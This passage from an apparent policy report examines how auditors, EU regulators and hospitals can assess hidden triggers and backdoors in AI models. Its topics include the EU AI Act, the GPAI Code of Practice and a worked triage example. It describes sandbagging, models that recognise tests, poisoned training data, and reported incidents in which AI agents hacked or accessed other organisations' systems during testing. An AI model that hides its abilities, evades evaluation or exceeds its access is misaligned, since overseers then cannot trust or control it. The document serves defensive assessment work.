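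Reviewers should also disclose the limits of their own work, so that readers can judge how independent the review was. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but that it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

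### Levels of assurance

American lawmakers and companies have made many proposals for outside assessment, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. A buyer who reads that an outsider has "audited" a model therefore needs to know what the audit covered and how deep it went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how thorough an audit is.

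| Level | Typical length and cost | Main access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, and some internal documents | Intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs and data, and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
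| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, training data and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception, and compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus facilities and hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision, and records of computing use help them detect undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 would use several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and chips that sign records of what they ran. Auditors would also take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought pilots and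 research might make them possible in 2027.

An audit's assurance level (AAL) describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The higher levels are designed mainly to catch companies that deceive their auditors. An honest company could satisfy AAL-4 and still have a model with an accidental trigger that neither the company nor the auditors can find. "Audited to AAL-4" is therefore a claim about the audit, and an assessor should not accept it as a claim that the model has no hidden triggers.

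### An invented example: a triage assistant

Suppose a company offers a hospital an assistant that reads emergency department nurses' notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs care. The details and figures in this example are invented. The company downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on old triage notes. It claims the assistant is "proven safe and free of backdoors" and offers three pieces of evidence.

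The company tested the assistant on 30,000 randomly chosen notes from the hospital's previous year, none of which it had used in training. It counted a failure whenever the assistant said that a patient who needed immediate treatment could wait. There were no failures, so by the 3/N bound the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 patients. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, that still allows about seven failures a year.

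But only 600 of the 30,000 patients needed immediate treatment, and only they could have produced a failure. For those patients, the bound is 3 in 600, or 1 in 200. The hospital should insist on that figure because it describes the people at risk. The tests also prove that the assistant can recognise emergencies, since it recognised all 600. They don't cover changes made after the test. If the hospital introduces a new form in January and its layout acts as a trigger, tests on last year's notes would not have revealed it.

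An independent laboratory scanned the finished model and found no trigger. It also scanned 30 copies in which another team had planted fixed phrases as triggers, and it found the trigger in 24. The hospital can accept a statement that gives these results and identifies the scanned file, but not one that calls the model "free of backdoors", because a trigger could still be present. If the assessor had put the chance of a trigger at 1% before the scan, the negative result would lower it to about 0.2%, assuming every plausible trigger is a fixed phrase. If only half of the plausible triggers are fixed phrases and the scanner misses all the others, the chance would fall only to about 0.6%.

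The company has complete records of its fine-tuning, including the data, the approvals and a signed copy of the final weights. For the downloaded model, it knows only the developer's name and that the file matches the published hash. It can claim to have fine-tuned that file on the listed notes, but not to know what data the original model learned from. The assessor therefore has little reason to lower the initial 1%.

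None of this evidence limits the harm if there is a trigger. The hospital could limit that harm by having the nurse rate each patient first and letting the assistant raise that rating but never lower it. The company could then claim that the assistant cannot lower the nurse's rating, provided it shows that the hospital's software enforces this. The claim that "a nurse checks every result, so errors cannot reach patients" would still be unacceptable, because nurses may come to rely on the assistant and rate less carefully.

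A trigger could also make the assistant rate everyone as an emergency, which would delay care for the patients who really are emergencies. The hospital would need to cap the number of upgrades per hour and return to its ordinary procedure when the assistant reaches the cap. Its safety case could then include this statement: "We do not know whether the downloaded model contains a trigger. If it does, the assistant could wrongly upgrade patients until it reaches the hourly cap, and it could fail to correct a nurse's mistake. The medical director accepts this risk for this department and this version of the model."

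## What EU assessors can demand of high-risk AI systems

A notified body is an independent assessor designated by an EU member state. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand further tests, training data and, as a last resort, the model itself, whereas the hospital in the last example can only negotiate with its supplier. However, providers assess most types of stand-alone high-risk system themselves, without a notified body. The Act also doesn't require anyone to show that a model has no hidden trigger.

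### When the rules start

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the sensitive areas that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification.
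- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale to private companies in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without having been assessed. A buyer should ask when the type first went on sale and, if it is exempt, require the evidence by contract.

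### What the provider has to show

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the AI system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

Poisoned training data is a known risk, even though no provider can foresee a particular trigger phrase. An assessor can therefore ask for a risk file that covers hidden triggers as a category, including the harm they could do. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or information for users. A cap on what the system may do is a design measure, so it can count as a way to reduce the risk even if nobody can find the trigger.

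Article 15 covers robustness and cybersecurity. How well the text in the European Commission's *Article 15* fits a hidden trigger depends on where the trigger came from:

- **Outsiders.** The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components. This is the clearest basis for demanding evidence about backdoors.
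- **Insiders.** An employee with legitimate access is not obviously an unauthorised third party. An assessor could argue that nobody is authorised to plant a backdoor, or could rely on the article's mention of "model flaws".
- **Accidents.** The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The year-triggered coding model is hardly consistent, but the article doesn't set a test for this.

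*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The main difficulty for assessors is that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of protection without giving a number. Instead, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 8, compliance also depends on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so assessors may be able to demand more as scanning methods improve.

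The July regulation confirms that some high-risk systems can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products. This applies only to the extent that the provider's declaration under that law covers those requirements. An assessor should check whether the declaration covers poisoned data and models or only ordinary software security.

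The provider records all this in its technical documentation. Annex IV requires the provider to describe any pre-trained models from other companies, the origin of the training data, how it cleaned that data, and its cybersecurity measures. The documentation must also include signed and dated test reports. The annex does not name access logs, signed checkpoints or scans of the weights, so an assessor may have to ask for them. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

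### Which systems go to a notified body

The route depends on the type of system and, in some cases, on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The Commission can also issue "common specifications" to fill gaps.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
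| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles, aircraft and, since July, machinery | Outside the Act's own procedure; their product laws are to include similar requirements |

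If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs a notified body, that role goes to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old paragraph on products, which the July regulation replaced.

A provider that assesses itself follows the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, which does not require any outsider to see the model. The provider checks its quality management system (its internal rules for designing, testing and monitoring the product) and its technical documentation. It also checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

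Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI requires only a one-time check, without the later audits that notified bodies carry out. They argue that inspecting a black-box system once is inconclusive because its behaviour may be unpredictable. An assessor therefore also has to examine how the organisation handles unexpected events and keep checking the system in use, which is a good argument for outside audits.

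The Commission can move the other seven Annex III areas to the notified-body route through a delegated act, without a new law. Under Article 43, it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

For products in Section A, the July regulation requires an assessment of the quality management system and preserves notified bodies' powers to demand data, tests and the model. Jacobs and colleagues had warned that the Commission's proposal would remove those powers. Where the product's own law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by following standards, they can do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

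Jacobs and colleagues also identify a gap for custom-made medical devices. Most of them don't need assessment by a notified body under medical device law, even when they carry a high risk. The AI Act therefore doesn't classify their AI safety components as high-risk, so its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply.

Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the triage assistant from the previous section would normally go through self-assessment. But software that informs treatment decisions is often also a medical device, and the July regulation requires systems in both groups to follow the product procedure. If medical device law requires a notified body for the assistant, that body can demand far more than the hospital could.

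An assessor must also be competent to examine a language model. The regulation creates separate designation codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. Notified bodies already approved under product laws can assess AI if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### What a notified body can demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives notified bodies the following powers:

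| What they can demand | When | What it can show about a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the training, validation and test data | When relevant and necessary for their task | Poisoned documents, if their filters recognise them |
| Further evidence or tests from the provider | When needed for a proper assessment | Who could change the model, and what scans found |
| Tests by the notified body itself | When the provider's tests are unsatisfactory | An independent failure rate, or the result of a search for a suspected trigger |
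| The model and its relevant parameters | As a last resort | The results of scans that the notified body controls |
| Access to premises, regular audits and extra tests | While it supervises the provider's quality management system | Whether the provider's practice matches its records |

A notified body has broad power to examine training data, but reading only a small sample would make little use of it. The body should have its own filters run over the whole dataset, which it can do remotely. If the data breaches the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. However, the provider may not have the training data for a model it downloaded.

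The power to demand further evidence and tests is probably the most useful, because Annex VII doesn't limit it to particular methods. A notified body could use it to make the provider run several scans, report all the results, and try the same scans on copies of the model with planted triggers. The body would have to explain how this helps it assess the Act's requirements, and it could reasonably cite the duty to have measures that detect poisoning.

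### The last-resort condition

A notified body gets access to "the training and trained models" only if access is necessary to assess conformity and the body makes a reasoned request. All other reasonable means must also "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". Since no behavioural test can rule out a hidden trigger, a notified body might argue that every system with a language model meets these conditions. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies to any access.

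The argument for access starts with Article 15. A notified body has to judge whether the provider's measures against poisoning are appropriate, but Lamerton and Roger's audits and the cryptographic proofs showed that querying a model may not reveal a backdoor. Requiring a million more tests to "exhaust" a method that can't establish whether the model has a backdoor makes little sense, and such tests are arguably not a "reasonable means" of checking.

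A provider could reply that if a general limit on testing were enough to justify access, the last resort would become the normal procedure for language models. The word "proven" suggests that the notified body has to try the alternatives on the particular system, and besides running behavioural tests, it can examine the training data or make the provider run the scans. The provider could also argue that access is unnecessary because the Act requires appropriate measures, not the absence of triggers, and its documents already show those measures. It could add that inspecting the weights can't rule out a trigger either.

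The last reply is weak. Access has to be necessary for the assessment, but it doesn't have to settle every question. A scan that finds a trigger would be decisive, and one that doesn't could still help show whether the provider's own scans were any good. The other replies are more persuasive. No court has ruled on the condition, since the requirements don't apply yet, but the wording favours the providers' view that the general inability of tests to rule out triggers is not enough to meet it.

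The notified body can therefore stop running behavioural tests earlier. It should then ask for the training data and provenance records, and require the provider to run specific scans. If the provider can't account for a pre-trained component, refuses a scan or reports results that nobody can check, the notified body has a strong case that other means have failed. Its request for access to the model should identify the Article 15 measure that it can't assess without that access. A request to "confirm that there is no backdoor" would be much weaker, because the Act doesn't require such confirmation and access couldn't provide it.

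The notified body should also list the files it needs. A provider might argue that "relevant parameters" means only some of the weights, but a scanner has to run the whole model. It is unclear whether "training and trained models" covers earlier checkpoints, which are useful for comparison.

### When another company holds the model

Many providers use a general-purpose model through its developer's servers, so they can't hand over the weights. The July regulation requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A company that breaches this duty can be fined. The duty covers open-source general-purpose models, but suppliers of other open-source components are exempt.

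The regulation doesn't expressly say that a notified body may inspect the supplier's weights. The provider should therefore include a right to inspect them in its contract with the supplier before it builds the product, and the notified body should ask at the start of the assessment to see that clause.

When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the new provider targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms may be enough to avoid these duties. The next section covers the duties of general-purpose model developers.

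### What harmonised standards will presume

Under Article 40, a system that complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But a standard might require providers to document their data sources and filter out known attacks without mentioning scanning the weights. A provider could then benefit from the presumption even though nobody had looked for a trigger in the model. An assessor should check which clauses deal with data poisoning, model poisoning and inconsistent behaviour, and ask for separate evidence on anything those clauses leave out.

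The standards are late, and the July regulation gives this as a reason for postponing the requirements. It requires the Commission to have support ready in time and to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws.

One of the drafts, prEN 18285, covers conformity assessment. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says it will set out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence for each requirement, and the roles of the provider and assessor. VDE's description doesn't mention a test for hidden triggers, which would fit better in a standard on robustness or cybersecurity. Neither the Act nor the July regulation requires those standards to include one, so an assessor shouldn't assume they will.

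### The proposal for random sampling

While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, proposed making statistics the core of conformity assessment. They complained that the draft required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. A provider, they argued, should have to do three things:

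1. Define the system's use precisely enough that someone else could draw random samples from it.
2. Use a risk analysis to set minimum performance requirements.
3. Test the finished model on new, independent random samples.

They compare an AI system to a knife that was developed using some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. It might cut those well but fail on another variety of apple, so the useful question is how often it fails in the kitchens it is meant for. They reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the tests would eventually leak into training.

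The company would have to specify the hospitals, patients and forms the triage assistant is meant for. If the risk analysis allowed the assistant to miss at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the 3/N bound would require a test on 3,000 randomly chosen emergencies with no misses, but the company had only 600.

Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling can't measure the risk of deliberate attacks, because attackers usually choose inputs from outside normal use. Their proposal would still have made claims about ordinary failure rates much more reliable. They also oppose rules that restrict how developers choose their training data, arguing that only tests of the final model show how it performs. That objection doesn't apply to transparency duties, and records of the training data are often more informative about hidden triggers than another random test.

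The final Act did not make random sampling compulsory. Article 9's "probabilistic thresholds" were already in the Commission's first draft, and Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data, a phrase that Nessler and colleagues called meaningless for test data without random sampling. A harmonised standard could still adopt their approach, and a notified body can request a test on randomly sampled data under its power to demand further tests.

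### Changes and monitoring after sale

Under the Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. But a provider that plans to retrain a model every month on new customer messages can't know in advance what those messages will contain, and some could be poisoned. An assessor should therefore accept such a plan only if it includes tests and scans for each update and specifies which results would stop the release.

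Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change it plans or discovers that could affect compliance, so it would have to report an intruder's edit to the weights if it found one. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. A provider that assesses itself makes the equivalent decision alone. Finding a trigger that was there from the start does not change the system, so it does not by itself require a new assessment under these rules, but the provider may still have to correct the system and report incidents.

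Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The Commission must publish guidance, including a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027. Monitoring may record a trigger that no test included, but an average error rate could hide it. For the triage assistant, the provider could compare the ratings with patients' later diagnoses, separately for each hospital, form and month. The provider should also keep the inputs, as far as privacy law allows, so that investigators can rerun suspicious cases. A notified body can check this monitoring and record-keeping during its regular audits.

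### Authorities and source code

Market surveillance authorities can investigate systems on sale, including those that providers assessed themselves. For most Annex III systems, these authorities are the first outsiders with the legal power to inspect their internals. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and datasets where their work requires it.

Authorities can also get the source code if they make a reasoned request and need the code to assess conformity. Tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents must first have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". This condition is easier to meet than the one in Annex VII, which uses "and" instead of "or". An authority could argue, without first running every possible test, that behavioural tests are insufficient for finding triggers.

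But source code may not be enough. It could reveal a signature check added beside the model, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, but not a trigger stored in the weights. Article 74 does not specify whether "source code" includes weights. An authority might instead use its general powers under EU market surveillance law to demand technical information and examine products, but a provider might challenge that.

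The Commission's AI Office has a clearer power over the systems it supervises directly. These include many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines, but generally not AI in products under Annex I. The July regulation lets the office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can also inspect premises, appoint outside experts and require companies to keep documents. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

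### What the declaration of conformity asserts

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Under Article 47, the declaration states that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider takes responsibility for that compliance. For hidden triggers, the provider is declaring that it has managed the foreseeable risks and taken appropriate measures against poisoning, given the state of the art, but not that the model has no trigger.

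The declaration may have been true even if someone later finds a trigger. A provider that filtered its data, ran the available scans and restricted what the system could do might have met the requirements. An authority could still argue that a system that fails whenever a certain word appears was never robust or consistent. The provider would be in a much weaker position if it had taken no measures against poisoning, or had recorded scans that it never ran.

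Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE marking does not protect a company from product liability, and that passing an assessment often doesn't show that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement. The declaration must list the standards the provider relied on and name any notified body involved. If it names none, the buyer should assume that no independent assessor has examined the model.

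## What regulators can demand of frontier developers

Many high-risk AI systems run on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of the model assesses its risks, decides whether they are acceptable and sends its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. The office can then demand more information, inspect the model and order changes. The Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for these models, however capable they are. They carry no CE marking, no notified body examines them, and developers can release them without approval. US state laws require less, mainly that developers publish their own safety rules and follow them.

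### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have four duties:

- Evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing.
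- Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- Track and report serious incidents, which the section on disclosure covers.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article doesn't mention hidden triggers or set a failure rate, and it applies to a trigger only if the potential harm is large enough. A backdoor that let an attacker insert security flaws into thousands of companies' code might well qualify. A trigger that made the triage assistant misjudge patients in one hospital probably would not, although the rules for high-risk systems would cover it.

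The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission endorsed in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control fits hidden triggers best, because it includes risks from misalignment and deception.

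Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

Under the Code, developers set their own limits. For each of the four risks, a developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It explains how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it adds a safety margin to allow for errors such as tests that underestimate the model. It may release the model only if the risk meets the developer's own criteria. The Code sets no maximum risk and no standard of proof, such as 95% confidence.

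Tiers based on capability are a poor fit for hidden triggers, because a model with a backdoor may be just as capable as the same model without one. Developers may also consider a model's tendencies when they define the tiers, but they don't have to.

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the day of release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided that an interim version with the main justification comes first. A regulator concerned about hidden triggers should look at three parts of the report:

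- **The justification.** The developer has to explain in detail why it accepts the risk, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office could ask whether these include finding a trigger in an earlier version of the model or poisoned documents in its training data.
- **The examples.** The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looked like, but even if all five are clean, the model could still misbehave in up to 45% of that test. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.
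- **The limits of the safeguards.** Samwald and colleagues give the example of safety training that makes later misbehaviour harder to identify. The sleeper agent experiments raised the same concern.

Developers must update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or they are about to release a better one. They must also update it if something seriously undermines the justification, which could include a major improvement in evaluation methods. If a new scanner finds triggers that older tools miss, a developer that relied on the older tools may have to reopen its assessment.

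The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for doing so. One way to satisfy the Code is to have a senior executive monitor the risk work without also running research or product development. The AI Office can therefore ask who accepted the risk of an undetected trigger, and whether that person was also responsible for releasing the model.

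### Tests for models that hide their abilities

A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires developers to minimise this risk with state-of-the-art methods, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training.

Suppose a developer's tier for dangerous hacking ability starts at a score of 50% on a set of tasks, and a new model scores 30%. The developer trains a copy of the model on solutions to a handful of other tasks, and the copy scores 55%. That small amount of training is unlikely to have taught the copy so much, so the original model probably had the ability all along. The developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

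This method works because the tester knows which ability to look for. With a hidden trigger, the tester may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. The Code's requirement for open-ended testing is more relevant here because it is meant to find unexpected behaviour. The Code also lists "model organisms" among its examples of evaluation methods. These are models, such as the sleeper agents, that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. The AI Office could cite this example when it asks developers to try their detection methods on copies of their models with planted triggers.

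Evaluations must also be reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity means the result carries over to other conditions, such as real use. External validity is the harder of the two to show when models recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra often recognised Apollo's tests as tests, so the AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI why it expects the results to hold in real use.

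The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond the "best practice" that developers generally accept. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that competitors use it too. The Code accepts less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk, but no method can do that for hidden triggers. Even a state-of-the-art method may miss most of them, so a developer can follow the Code and still release a model with a hidden trigger.

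### Outside evaluators

The Code also normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) likens black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. The Code calls for evaluators to have access adequate for the risk, including, where appropriate, the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

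Evaluators also need enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, but Apollo had only three days with Astra.

The requirement for outside evaluation has two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets certain conditions. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no reason the risk would be materially higher.

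The second exception could allow a company to release a backdoored model without outside testing. For example, a contractor might poison the training data for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model without the company's knowledge. If the smaller model scores lower on every benchmark, it could meet all the conditions. The AI Office should therefore ask what evidence the developer has about the new model's data and training, in addition to its benchmark scores.

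After release, the developer has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It also can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. Training on the tests could teach a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

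### Tampering by insiders

The Code covers insiders more explicitly than the rules for high-risk systems do. Developers have to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, limit the number of people with direct access, and check training data for signs of tampering. They also have to test their staff's integrity periodically. A developer can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

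Most of the security measures are meant to prevent or detect theft, such as encrypting the weights, recording where every copy is stored and raising an alarm if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. These measures would do little to reveal that an authorised engineer had changed a few neurons in the original file. The Code doesn't specifically require signed checkpoints or a log of every change to the weights, so the AI Office would have to ask for them.

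The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could get a better model for free, but much less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a mediocre model can still harm its users. A separate measure lists reviews of training data for poisoning as one way to gather information about risks, but doesn't require them.

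### What the AI Office can order

The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand that developers of general-purpose models hand over the documents that Article 55 requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could use this power to get a list of every scan a developer ran, the results, and the names of those who could change the weights.

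According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives.

In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spelled out what access the developer may have to provide:

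- **The weights and source code.** Microsoft's trigger scanner and other methods that need the model files would then be possible.
- **The running model.** Evaluators can inspect and change its internal state as it works, so they could record its activations or replace some of them.
- **Everything that employees can access.** This would probably include earlier checkpoints.
- **Access without logging.** The Commission can make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The developer then couldn't use those logs to learn which triggers they tried and train the next version to pass.

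The AI Office's powers go well beyond those of a notified body, which can access the model only as a last resort. The AI Office's access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but a developer can't insist that it run every behavioural test first.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with other AI developers, in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may make experts harder to find, because many of the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it by working for developers.

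If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A working trigger that made a widely used model launch cyberattacks would surely justify such a concern, but the inability to rule out a trigger probably wouldn't, since that is true of every large language model.

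The Commission may find it easier to show that a developer's process was inadequate than to show that its model has a hidden trigger. A developer that never looked for hidden behaviour, or ignored a well-known method without explanation, may have breached the duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations whether or not its model has a trigger. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

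### How the AI Office has used its powers

The European Commission's powers to enforce these AI Act obligations took effect on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers available if those discussions aren't enough.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the subjects included protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, how companies handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and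 how they monitor models after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

The next requests came after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems, both during testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

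In November the Commission asked more questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Of the questions made public, this is the closest to hidden triggers, because a developer that can't follow a model's reasoning has one less way to notice that something has set off unusual behaviour.

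By 6 December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet used its power to evaluate a model.

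The investigations may depend on whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned this. The question also matters for hidden triggers, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but only for companies that signed it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

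### What the leading companies try to show

The Code lets each developer decide what it must show before accepting the risk of dangerous hidden behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used quite different arguments for accepting it.

| Company | Claim | Evidence | Main weakness for hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one ability it would need to cause severe harm covertly | Tests of covert action and of how well the model understands its own situation | A trigger can cause harm without any such ability |
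| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra never attacked the honeypots in its hacking exercises | Counts of what the model did in those tests | The tests may not have included the trigger |
| Anthropic | The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | A risk report that also argues that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated | The safeguards have to work when the model misbehaves |

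DeepMind's argument follows from the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, under which it assessed whether a model had enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. That test suits a model that schemes, but a poisoned coding model needs neither ability. The argument also gets harder to make as models improve, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model.

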